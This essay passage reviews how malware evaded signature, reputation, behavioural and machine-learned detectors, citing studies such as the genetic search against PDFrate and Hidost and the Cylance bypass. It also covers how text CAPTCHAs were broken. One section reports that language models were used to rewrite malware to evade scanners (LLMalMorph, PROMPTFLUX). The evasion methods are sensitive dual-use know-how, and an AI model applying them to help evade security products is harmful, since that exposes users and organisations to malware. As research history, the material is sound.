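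These viruses did not do damage on the same scale. When Perriot and colleagues wrote about Simile, samples from some large companies in Spain indicated a minor outbreak. The virus was so complex that it accidentally ruined some of the files it infected, and the person who adapted it into a third version could not get its message to display properly.

### Packing and a new file for each victim

Attackers found an easier way to change a program's bytes. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a small loader that restores it in memory. Many legitimate developers pack their software to make it smaller or harder to copy, so a scanner cannot reject every packed file. Even signs of a specific virus can be ambiguous. When encrypted, Zmist made one section of a program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk, but ordinary compressed programs can have the same size difference.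 Li, Li and colleagues list repacking with encryption and polymorphism among the techniques that evade signatures in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2021).

Viruses such as Simile had to carry their mutation engines, so researchers could study the engine in any copy they captured. Malware that arrives by email or download does not need to copy itself. Its author can keep the engine on a server and send a different file to each victim, so researchers see only the files it produces. By 2006, about 80% of the malware that the security company Sophos detected consisted of Trojans, which pose as useful programs and do not replicate. An attacker who distributes malware this way can replace it as soon as scanners begin to detect it.

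### Judging a file by its history

Antivirus companies needed a faster way to respond than sending customers lists of signatures. By 1997 IBM was preparing to test a system that would identify a new virus and distribute a way to detect and remove it within minutes. Scanners later began to consult the antivirus company's servers while checking a file, a step called a cloud lookup. The scanner sends a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and the server returns what the company knows about the file. When the company finds a new threat on one customer's computer, it can protect all the others without waiting for them to download an update.

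A list of malicious hashes is even easier to evade than a list of signatures, because changing any byte gives the file a new hash. Hash lookups are more useful for file reputation, a score based on facts such as how many computers have a file and how long ago it first appeared. A popular program has the same hash on millions of computers, but a file made for one victim has no history, so the change that defeats a signature also makes the file look suspicious. A small developer's new program or a company's internal tool has no history either, so a reputation system can wrongly flag it.

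Code signing reduces this problem. The developer adds a cryptographic signature to the file, as DKIM does for email, so a new version can inherit the developer's reputation. As with email, the signature does not prove that the signer is honest or has kept the private key safe. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

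### Why behaviour is harder to disguise

Malware has to act on a computer to be useful to its author. Ransomware, for example, has to read a victim's files and make the originals unreadable. Behavioural monitoring watches for such actions on the real computer and blocks the program responsible. Even if the attacker keeps rewriting the ransomware's instructions, the program still encrypts thousands of documents.

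Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* why it is hard for attackers to disguise a program's behaviour. Replacing a request to write a file with a request to read one may make the program look different to a detector, but the program then no longer does its job. Attackers can instead add harmless requests around the necessary ones, as Rosenberg had already demonstrated. That attack took much more work than adding text to the end of a file, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

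This advantage disappears when legitimate programs do the same things. Backup software reads all of a user's documents, and disk encryption software rewrites them. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker or something the user accepted in return for a free service. The program would do the same thing in each case, and only the user's wishes would differ.

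Cohen and Evans disagree about whether perfect behavioural detection is possible. Cohen argued that it is not, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. A compiler can produce a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition, and whether it does so depends on its input. Detecting that in advance would require the perfect detector he had already ruled out. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect behavioural monitor, because it can intervene as the program acts and doesn't need to predict what the program will do. A monitor could block every attempt to alter a program file, but this would also block compilers and software updates, so it would still have to distinguish the alterations it should allow.

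An attacker can also evade detection by acting slowly. Cohen suggested raising an alarm when a program does something normally rare too often, but recognised that a virus could stay below the limit if its author knew the limit. The virus would still have to act more slowly. Slowing it down helps against ransomware, which has to encrypt many files before anyone notices, but much less against a thief who needs a single document.

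Many attackers now avoid bringing in suspicious programs. AVLab's independent *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (January 2026) describes attacks that rely on tools already built into Windows. These tools have good reputations and valid digital signatures, and administrators use them every day. A security product may not detect such an attack until the attack is already running or contacting the attacker's server. A test that counts only whether a product detected an attack would therefore give equal credit for stopping it before it started and after it had begun to steal data.

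### New files every day

By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS. In 2025, Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day, or about 10,000 every half hour, according to its report *The number of the year*. The daily average was 7% higher than in the previous year. AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario* (2019) counted 376,639 new samples a day in 2018. The company's running statistics page, *Malware*, now gives a figure of more than 450,000 a day, which includes programs that are unwanted but not clearly malicious.

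These numbers depend heavily on what each company counts. Li and colleagues cite a Kaspersky figure of 21.6 million unique malicious files for 2018, or about 59,000 a day. That is less than a sixth of AV-TEST's figure for the same year. More files do not necessarily mean more attacks. A criminal who used to send one file to 1,000 people, and now sends each of them a different version, has added 999 files to the count without attacking anyone new.

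The number of new files mostly reflects how easy it has become to produce a variant. Dark Avenger's successors spent months on engines that emulators defeated within hours, while a criminal with a packer can make thousands of new files automatically. Successful attacks have not become easier by nearly as much, because the attacker still has to deliver the file, overcome its lack of reputation and avoid the behavioural monitor. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only briefly, which suggests that attackers have to keep replacing them.

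Attackers have clearly beaten fixed signatures on separability. BriefGlance's *Cyber Defenses Crumble as Unique Malware Surges Over 1500%* (2026), a summary of a security industry report, reports that 23% of malware got past traditional defences in the last quarter of 2025. Someone must have detected those files by another method to count them, so the figure shows the weakness of the older methods but is little evidence of how well products that combine several methods work. It also leaves out any malware that every method missed. Companies now add classifiers trained on program files to these products, partly to recognise previously unseen variants.

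It is harder to judge whether virus writers or defenders are ahead in terms of harm. Emulators and better scanners kept most polymorphic viruses from becoming serious problems, and metamorphic viruses, the hardest to detect, caused few outbreaks. Much simpler programs spread further. Ször and Ferrie noted in 2001 that people with little skill were assembling mass-mailing worms from published code. For later years, counts of malicious files don't show how much harm was done, because a single ransomware infection can shut down a hospital while thousands of blocked files do no damage.

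All these layers burden legitimate users. Scans take time, and Nachenberg warned that a company could spend significant time and money investigating a false alarm. Reputation systems also burden honest developers, whose new programs may trigger warnings until enough people have installed them anyway. A large software company rarely has this problem, because its digital signature is already familiar.

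## Machine-learned malware detectors

Antivirus companies can write signatures only for malware that someone has already captured. To catch malware nobody had seen, researchers and companies began training detectors on large collections of harmless and malicious files, much as developers had trained spam filters on email.

A learned detector first turns each file into a list of features. Static features come from inspecting the file without running it and include the text it contains, the permissions it requests and the operating system functions it can call. Dynamic features come from running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm. Some detectors let a neural network choose the features. Li and colleagues describe one, MalConv, which takes in up to about two million raw bytes of a Windows program and learns which patterns matter.

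These features can reveal a new variant because malware authors reuse code, and because a program's purpose limits what its author can remove. An app that secretly sends expensive text messages needs permission to send them, even if the rest of the file has changed. If the detector has learned that this permission often appears in malware alongside certain other features, it can recognise the new version. Fewer features are visible to it when a packer hides the code, or when the app downloads its harmful part after installation.

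### Altering a program without breaking it

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the score and shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The result is still a picture, whereas a program altered in the same way would probably crash.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe several further difficulties. A program either calls a function or doesn't, so there are few changes as small as making a pixel slightly lighter. A program's behavior may also depend on its input, so an altered version has to work with every input it receives on a victim's computer. Many detectors combine several types of features, some of which are much harder to change than others. Android apps, for example, have to declare the permissions they use. Li and colleagues point out that deleting a declaration to make an app look more innocent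 causes an error when the app runs.

An attacker therefore needs a way to check that each altered file still works. An attacker with a test computer can do this given time and patience, and researchers have shown that a program can automate most of the checking.

### PDF detectors and an automatic search

PDF documents can carry code that exploits flaws in the software that opens them. *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) introduced a detector for such files, later known as PDFrate. It uses 202 features, such as the number of fonts in a document and the length of its title. Many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data and features, classify the file, and its score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious.

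Smutz and Stavrou trained the detector on 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, and tested it on 100,000 from a university network, of which 297 were malicious. It caught more than 99% of the malicious documents, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.2%. At those rates, it would raise about 294 correct alarms and up to 199 false ones. The detector still worked well when they reduced the influence of its most useful features, so they concluded that it would resist an attacker who imitated harmless documents, even one who knew its features and training data.

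*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013) presented a second detector, Hidost, which records the paths from a document's root to the objects inside it. Its developers tried the strongest imitation attack they could think of, and the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

PDFrate was available as a website that scored any PDF submitted to it. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* examined what an attacker could learn from such a service. PDFrate's documentation described 135 of its features, and the researchers Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov used these to build a copy, Mimicus, that performed almost as well as the original. An attacker with a copy can test files without the defender knowing.

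Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested an automatic attack on two malware detectors, Mimicus and Hidost. The attack used genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. The search started with a malicious PDF that the detector caught and produced 48 randomly altered copies. It opened each copy in a sandbox to check that the copy still contacted the same internet addresses as the original, and obtained the detector's score. The most promising copies became the starting point for the next round, for up to 20 rounds. The search also reused sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files.

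It found a version of each of the 500 malicious files that still worked and got past PDFrate, and did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, most of it spent running the files in the sandbox.

Both detectors had relied on features that malware authors could easily change but had never needed to. For example, malicious PDFs in the training data rarely contained fonts, because their authors had not bothered to include any text. The font count was therefore a strong clue on stored files, though fonts have nothing to do with the attack.

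The evasive versions that the search found against Hidost also got past PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, but those found against PDFrate got past Hidost for only two. An attacker who could not test against PDFrate could therefore have developed evasive files against Hidost instead.

The 100% figure for Hidost was too high. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found an error in how the attack software had extracted Hidost's features. After correcting it, they repeated the attack on 100 files, and 84% evaded detection. They also tested a revised version of Hidost, which its developers had designed partly to be harder to evade, and 98% evaded detection.

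Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees an exact score for every file and that the detector never changes. A defender could try hiding the scores, but *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) tested an attack that works without them, and it also evaded PDFrate and Hidost every time. Another defence is to look for the probing. The system in *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) checks the sequence of files users submit for signs that someone is adjusting a file to get it accepted. In laboratory tests on Android and Windows malware, it cut the evasion rate of such attacks by more than 80%. This helps a company that runs its detector on its own servers, but not one whose detector an attacker can copy and test in private.

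### Hardening a detector and what it costs

Tong and colleagues tested whether retraining could stop the genetic search. They attacked the detector, added the examples that evaded it to its training data, retrained it and repeated this. One version of the attack used the genetic search itself, starting from 40 malicious files, and another used a much faster simulation that switched features on and off without producing working files.

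The simulation could make changes that no real attacker could, such as removing the part of a document that launches the harmful code. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. They found 8 among the 6,087 features of the 2013 Hidost and 7 among the 961 of the revised version. They then repeated the simulation with those features held constant. The table shows how many of 100 new malicious files each detector still caught when the genetic search altered them to avoid detection.

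| Detector | Original | Retrained on the genetic search | Retrained on simulated changes | Retrained on simulated changes, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, revised version | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |

Retraining on the genetic search looks like the best choice for the 2013 version and barely affected accuracy on ordinary files. But it protected the detectors mainly against that attack. Tong and colleagues also tried MalGAN, an attack in which a neural network chooses harmless features to add. In most cases, detectors retrained on the genetic search caught none of the MalGAN files, while those trained with conserved features fixed caught all of them.

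A detector that used only the eight conserved features of the 2013 Hidost resisted the genetic search completely, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of the malware even at a false-positive rate of 4%. On the university network where Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate, those rates would mean about 4,000 false alarms and only 264 correct ones. Harmless files can have conserved features too, so a feature that an attacker cannot remove may still be a poor way to distinguish malware from harmless files.

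Hardening reduced performance less in the full detectors. Most kept excellent scores on the curve that plots detection against false positives, and they lost performance mainly at the low false-positive rates that users need. When Tong and colleagues set the revised Hidost's false-positive rate below 1%, the version retrained on unrestricted simulated changes caught markedly less ordinary malware than the original. Keeping the conserved features fixed reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

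The copy of PDFrate caught only 2% of the files disguised by the genetic search when it used the exact value of each feature, but it caught all of them when it recorded only whether each value was zero. A stronger imitation attack still got some files past this version. Attackers can also insert malicious code into a harmless document, which leaves most of the structure looking normal. This attack still got some files past the structural detectors, and Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors of this type may be inherently difficult to harden.

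### Drebin and Android apps

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built a detector for Android apps that could run on a phone in about ten seconds. It collects the permissions an app requests, the functions it calls, the internet addresses in its code and five other kinds of information. In the experiments, this produced about 545,000 possible features. Training gives each one a weight, and the score is a simple sum:

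score of an app = sum of the weights of all the features it contains

Drebin classifies the app as malicious if the score is above a threshold. Because the score is a sum, Drebin can show the user which features contributed most. In the FakeInstaller malware family, which secretly sends expensive text messages, a function for sending messages contributed 1.12 to the score on average and the permission to send them 0.84.

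On a collection of 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, Drebin caught 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless apps. It caught more malware than nine of ten commercial scanners did, but those scanners wrongly flagged at most 0.3%. Drebin's developers considered 1% acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012. If the errors fell at random, about a third of users with that many apps would see at least one false alarm. At that rate, an app store that checked a million harmless apps would wrongly reject 10,000.

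The developers also tested how well Drebin recognised malware families missing from its training data. It did poorly at first, but adding just ten examples of a family raised average detection by more than 25%. Many members of a family were slightly modified copies of the same app, so Drebin could learn most of their shared features from a few examples.

Drebin adds up weights, like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, and has a similar weakness. An attacker can add features typical of harmless apps or avoid the features with the largest positive weights. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested evasion attacks on Drebin and proposed a version that spreads the weight more evenly over many features. The attacker then has to change more of the app to get the same reduction in score.

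### An attack on a commercial product

PDFrate and Drebin were research systems, but in July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reported a way to evade the learned detector in Cylance's commercial antivirus product. The method worked for all ten malicious programs that Skylight had selected as the most common that May, and for nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the case as an attack on a neural network that inspects files without running them.

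BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, replied that the method bypassed only one component of the product and that it was distributing a fix. Skylight had shown that real malware could get past a commercial detector, but not how much of that malware would have infected a computer running the whole product.

### How quickly detectors age

Drebin's developers split their collection at random, so the training data could include apps newer than those in the test, which is impossible for a detector in real use. *TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), argued that random splits and unrealistic proportions of malware had inflated published results. Some studies had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the malware and most of its alarms are real.

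Pendlebury and colleagues used about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of the following two years. The Drebin method averaged an F1 score of about 0.58 over that period. Ordinary concept drift could explain the decline in its performance.

Regular retraining slows the decline. Hidost's developers ran their detector on 440,000 PDF files over ten weeks, retraining it every week. It did better than the best antivirus engine they compared it with in seven of those weeks, equally well in one and worse in two, when large numbers of unfamiliar files arrived.

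Researchers often use existing scanners to label new files. Drebin's developers counted an app as malicious only if at least two of ten scanners flagged it, so their test left out any malware that the scanners could not yet detect. EMBER2024, a public benchmark of more than 3.2 million files in six formats, addresses this problem with a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products initially missed. Its training files also predate its test files, as TESSERACT recommended.

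### Malware and language models

Language models can rewrite a program's source code, which changes the finished file more deeply than packing does. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested this by having an openly available model rewrite ten Windows malware programs one function at a time, using six strategies such as optimising or reorganising the code. Of the 618 resulting variants, 449 (73%) triggered fewer antivirus engines than the originals.

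Most of the reductions were modest. For three of the more complex programs, average detection on VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on a file, fell by 10% to 15% relative to the original. If 50 scanners had recognised the original, about 43 to 45 would still recognise the variant. The engines also relied mainly on signatures and other static checks, so the test provides little evidence about products that monitor what a program does.

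The rewriting worked much better against one learned detector, with up to 91% of attempts succeeding for particular programs and strategies, although the researchers had not designed it to beat learned detectors. Evasive variants are useful only if they still work, and for four of the programs, at least 66% did. Some variants would not compile until a person fixed errors in them. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so an attacker would probably need less manual work now.

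Some malware calls a language model while running. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, which prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that scanners would not recognise it. PROMPTFLUX was still under development and could not yet break into a victim's network. Russian state hackers had already used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It used a model to generate the commands for collecting files. Programs like these have to contact a model over the internet, so a defender may notice the connection and the model's provider can block it.

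A later Google report said hackers had used a language model to find an unknown flaw in a popular tool for administering websites. According to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, a summary of the report, Google believed a criminal had planned to exploit the flaw on a large scale and that its discovery prevented this. The report also warned of malware that rewrites its decryption routine and adds useless instructions each time it spreads. Polymorphic viruses already did both in the early 1990s. A language model could make such changes more varied, and a malware author who uses one doesn't have to build a mutation engine.

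*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much malware of this kind reaches real computers. Unit 42 collected 405 malicious files with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from the company's customers. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 had raised alerts. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand in its name.

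The 12 files are weak evidence about AI's effect on evasion. Seven were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, and researchers believe its author used a language model to write part of it. Another was ordinary malware that Unit 42 included because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. Even if the 12 had been independent, a product that missed one file in five would have had about a 7% chance of catching them all.

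Unit 42's records of customers' computers also end in June 2025, more than a year before it published the report, and cover only computers running its parent company's product. Its collection of 405 came from files that somebody had already identified, so it could not include malware that nobody had noticed. The parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells the product that performed so well.

Even if AI does not help malware evade detectors, it can let attackers do more harm by making more attempts. In one small example, FunkSec's author built the seven versions within six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of help from a language model.

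### Does laboratory evasion predict success in the field?

Laboratory tests have been a good guide to whether a determined attacker can get past a particular detector. Xu and colleagues needed only a desktop computer to evade detection, and Skylight showed that a commercial detector could be just as vulnerable. Laboratory tests may understate the danger, because a skilled person can find changes that a random search would miss.

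These experiments are a much poorer guide to how many attacks succeed in practice. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker unlimited attempts against a detector that never changed, and counted a success when one classifier accepted the file. On a real computer, the file would still have to get past the security product's other layers.

The most widespread file in Unit 42's study posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid digital signature at first kept static checks from flagging it, so a test of those checks alone would have counted it as a successful evasion. The product then detected that the signer was unusual for each organisation and that the file's contents looked packed or encrypted. A sandbox analysis confirmed that the file was malicious, and according to Unit 42 it never ran successfully on a protected computer.

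## Distorted-text CAPTCHAs and the ways of solving them

Spam filters and malware scanners examine something the attacker made, whereas a CAPTCHA is a puzzle made by the defender, and the attacker has to recognise what is in it. The search engine AltaVista introduced an early version in the late 1990s to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. Free email services later adopted CAPTCHAs because spammers' programs were opening thousands of accounts a minute.

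Online polls had the same problem. In November 1999, the website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote their own. Both universities received more than 21,000 votes, and MIT won by 124. No other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that set out the theory of such tests, tells this story.

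### A test built on an unsolved problem

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a person questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer, so it has to generate and grade a test that it could not pass. It can do this because distorting a word is much easier than reading a distorted one. The program picks a word, draws it, bends the drawing and adds clutter, then checks the response against the word it picked.

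von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA with three numbers, α, β and η. At least a share α of people must pass more than a share β of the time. Any program that passes more than a share η of the time must be convertible into a solution to a hard problem in AI. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution would be difficult to find. Nobody can prove that a program will never pass, since the human brain passes and is, on a mechanistic view, a program itself. Cryptographers accept a similar risk when they assume that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers.

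The researchers called this arrangement "win-win" because either the test keeps programs out or somebody has solved a useful AI problem. This works only if attackers have no shortcut, so the researchers required the test's code to be public, with only its random choices kept secret. In their example, a test draws its questions from a secret book, and an attacker who gets hold of the book can pass without advancing AI.

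They also knew that most precisely stated and publicised AI problems had eventually been solved. Once a problem was solved, a website could switch to another. Until then, it could widen any gap between the pass rates of people and programs by repeating the test. Suppose people pass 90% of the time and the best program 10%. If the site sets five puzzles and requires four correct answers, people still pass about 92% of the time, but the program passes only about 0.05% of the time. However, every user then has to solve at least four puzzles, and repetition helps only while people are better than programs.

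The defender therefore assumes that almost everyone can read the puzzle quickly and that no available program can. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that language and disability affect whether the first assumption holds. A website must also assume, although the definition doesn't include this, that the person who solves the puzzle is the one who wants the account.

### Finding the letters

Yahoo protected its email accounts with EZ-Gimpy, which showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. In 2003, Mori and Malik attacked it in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, using a general method for matching shapes. Because EZ-Gimpy's code was public, they could generate their own test images. One version of their program, which began by looking for individual letters, identified the word in 158 of 191 images (83%). Another, which matched whole words, identified it in 176 (92%).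 They also attacked Gimpy, a harder test that showed overlapping pairs of words and asked for any three of the words. Their program passed on 8 of 24 images (33%).

EZ-Gimpy was weak even against guessing. It drew its words from a list of 561, so a program that always gave the same answer would have been right about once in 561 attempts.

In 2004, Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, attacked six tests, using another name for CAPTCHAs. For each, they labelled 2,500 images by hand. They wrote a short program to find the letters and trained a neural network to recognise each one. The chance of solving a puzzle is then

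share of puzzles solved = s × rⁿ

where s is the share of puzzles in which the program correctly separates the letters, r is the share of single letters it recognises, and n is the number of letters.

| Test | Letters separated (s) | Single letters recognised (r) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
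| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

The letters in Google's CAPTCHAs often touched, which made them hard to separate. The program would have solved 48% of Google's puzzles if it had separated the letters perfectly, while recognizing them perfectly would have raised its score only to 10%.

The Microsoft researchers then tested a neural network and 44 employees of a large software company on single letters with seven kinds of distortion and clutter (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition in Reading based Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*). The network matched or beat the people on all seven, and its lead was greatest on some of the most distorted letters. At the strongest setting for fine ripples, it still recognised more than 96% of letters, while people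 had begun to do poorly at much milder settings. Distorting the letters further would therefore stop people before it stopped programs.

Separating the letters was the last step at which people were clearly better than programs. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) explains why this step was hard for a program. The program has to look for a letter at many positions in the image. Fragments of letters and clutter can take almost any shape, so no training set can cover them all, and the program mistakes some of them for letters. It then has to choose the right combination of candidates. If it finds 20 candidates for an eight-letter puzzle, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of them.

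Microsoft's next design added thick arcs that looked like pieces of letters. Microsoft kept these arcs off the actual letters because the researchers had found that people could still read at least 92% of characters when such arcs stayed clear, but did much worse when many arcs crossed the letters.

When 38 employees tried two designs of this kind, they read about 90% of the characters correctly. The researchers considered this very good, but a user has to get all eight characters right to solve a puzzle. If errors were random, people who read 91% of characters correctly would solve only 47% of puzzles. The true share was probably higher because errors probably clustered in a few difficult images, but the researchers wanted people to solve about 90% of puzzles.

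Differences between the arcs and the letters also helped attackers. Yan and El Ahmad's 2008 paper *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* described a program that treated each connected shape as a separate object and discarded those that looked like arcs. The arcs tended to have few pixels, lay near the edge of the image and never contained closed loops, unlike letters such as A and B.

The researchers designed the attack after studying 100 puzzles and tested it on 500 others. It separated all eight characters more than 90% of the time, taking about 80 milliseconds per puzzle on an ordinary desktop computer. If a neural network then recognised 95% of single characters, the attack would solve about 60% of puzzles (0.9 × 0.95⁸), which is also Yan and El Ahmad's estimate. Microsoft's designers had aimed to keep programs' success rate below 0.01%.

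These attacks did not always bring the scientific progress that was supposed to make up for a broken test. Mori and Malik tried to solve a general problem in recognising objects, but Yan and El Ahmad solved several earlier CAPTCHAs almost every time just by counting the pixels in each separated letter, so the websites lost their protection and AI researchers learned little.

### Why a poor solver is good enough

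A person who fails one puzzle in three may give up on a website, but a program can simply try again. Chellapilla and Simard based the 0.01% target on the cost of the alternative, which is to hire people. A program is cheaper than a person when

program's success rate > cost of one automatic attempt ÷ cost of one correct human answer

Suppose an automatic attempt costs a thousandth of a cent in computing and bandwidth, and a person charges a tenth of a cent per answer.

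| Solver | Success rate | Attempts per account | Cost per 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program at the designers' target | 0.01% | 10,000 | $100 |
| Poor program | 1% | 100 | $1 |
| Good program | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 cents |
| Hired people, paid for every answer | 90% | 1.1 | $1.11 |

The poor program costs slightly less than hired people, even though it fails 99 times out of 100. *Re: CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 study of the market for CAPTCHA answers by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, mentions that Gmail accounts typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market. At that price, a seller using the poor program would make $7 per 1,000 accounts before any other costs, and improving the program to a 90% success rate would add only 99 cents.

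Websites can limit failed attempts. Motoyama and colleagues note that many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failures. If a site allows six, a program with a 1% success rate needs about 17 addresses for every account it creates. An attacker with a botnet has plenty of addresses, but the site can also infer from a large number of failures that somebody is using a solver, and then change its puzzles.

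### Buying answers from people

Attackers could also avoid the technical problem by hiring people to read the puzzles. In 2006, an employer advertised for a full-time CAPTCHA solver and received bids of about $10 per 1,000 answers. Within a few years, retail services had automated the exchange. A customer's program sent the picture to the service, a worker typed the answer, and the service returned it in time for the program to complete the form.

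Motoyama and colleagues tested eight of these services between September 2009 and February 2010, sending each one a puzzle every five minutes. The puzzles were of 26 types. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, fast enough for most websites, and seven of the eight services were right 86% to 89% of the time. These percentages are approximate because the researchers treated the most common answer as the correct one. When they checked about 1,000 puzzles by hand, that method was wrong or gave no answer for about 8%.

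The services could handle large orders. One solved up to 41 puzzles a second without reaching its limit, which implied at least 400 to 500 workers online at once. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent puzzles with the instruction "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Most workers copied the words, but 78% of those who gave a time were in the time zone that includes China. Pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 answers in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to countries with lower wages.

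People could also adapt to a new kind of puzzle without anyone writing new software. In December 2009, Microsoft began using a test in which visitors had to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one service was selling answers for $4 per 1,000, although only 47% were correct.

Paid workers largely replaced software in the CAPTCHA-solving market. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that if a program cost $10,000 to develop and solved 30% of puzzles, an attacker would have to use it 65 million times before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per 1,000 puzzles. Websites usually changed their puzzles well before a program had been used that many times. The owner of one solving service, who had tried software, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

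From this, they concluded that "the conscientious defender has largely won the war" against software. They thought CAPTCHAs, unlike spam filtering and malware detection, favoured the defender, because a website could easily change its puzzles while the attacker had the harder task of recognising them.

Yet the same websites were letting in many automated accounts. Krebs on Security (2010) called CAPTCHAs "little more than a speed bump" for people who created fake accounts in bulk. Krebs on Security (2012) described them as ineffective as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

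Motoyama and colleagues agreed that a CAPTCHA could not keep out a well-funded attacker, but argued that it was still useful because it imposed a cost. They used the Storm study's estimate of spam revenue, about $0.00001 per message. At that rate, a spammer who pays $0.001 for a CAPTCHA answer has to send about 100 messages from the new account to recover the cost. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. They warned against relying on the exact revenue figure, because it came from a single study and mail from a webmail account was more likely to be delivered than the spam in that study.

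On this view, a website should use the CAPTCHA as an inexpensive first step and save more intrusive checks for suspicious cases. Google was already asking some people to confirm a phone number, for example after several sign-ups from one address. Gmail accounts then became hard to buy at any price, according to anecdotal reports.

The low price of human labour also limited what a better puzzle could achieve. Even a puzzle that ordinary people could read but no program could solve would have added only $1 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

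### Reading the whole image at once

Defenders had an advantage over software as long as attackers had to write new code for each new design. In 2011, Elie Bursztein and two colleagues at Stanford University tested a more general tool on 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites and broke 13 of them, counting a success rate of 1% or more as a break. The tool did not break Google's own CAPTCHA or reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009.

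reCAPTCHA made use of the work people put into these puzzles. von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, describe how it showed users words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read. Each puzzle paired an unread word with one whose answer was already known, and a user who got the known word right passed.

In tests by Motoyama and colleagues, a program written specially for reCAPTCHA solved 30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. reCAPTCHA changed its images again within weeks of the program's release, and nobody had updated the program by June 2010.

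In 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google trained a neural network that read a string of characters directly from an image, without separating them first. They had developed it to read house numbers in Google Street View photographs. It was 99.8% accurate on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA. In experiments by Motoyama and colleagues, people had read older reCAPTCHA images with 75% to 90% accuracy. The images differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 99.8% was well above any accuracy a defender could require of people.

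A spammer in 2013 might not have been able to do the same, because Google ran reCAPTCHA and so had far more puzzles with known answers than an outsider could easily collect. A 2014 program is better evidence of what attackers could do. It learned to separate and recognise characters together, and solved 33% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles and 5% of Yahoo's with no adjustment for either design. Both rates were far above the old target. If a website changed its puzzles, an attacker could now collect new examples and retrain the same program, which is much less work than inventing a new way to find the letters.

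By 2017, solving text CAPTCHAs no longer required many training examples. That year, researchers at the AI company Vicarious reported a vision model that solved about 67% of reCAPTCHA's text puzzles after learning mainly from clean images of single letters.

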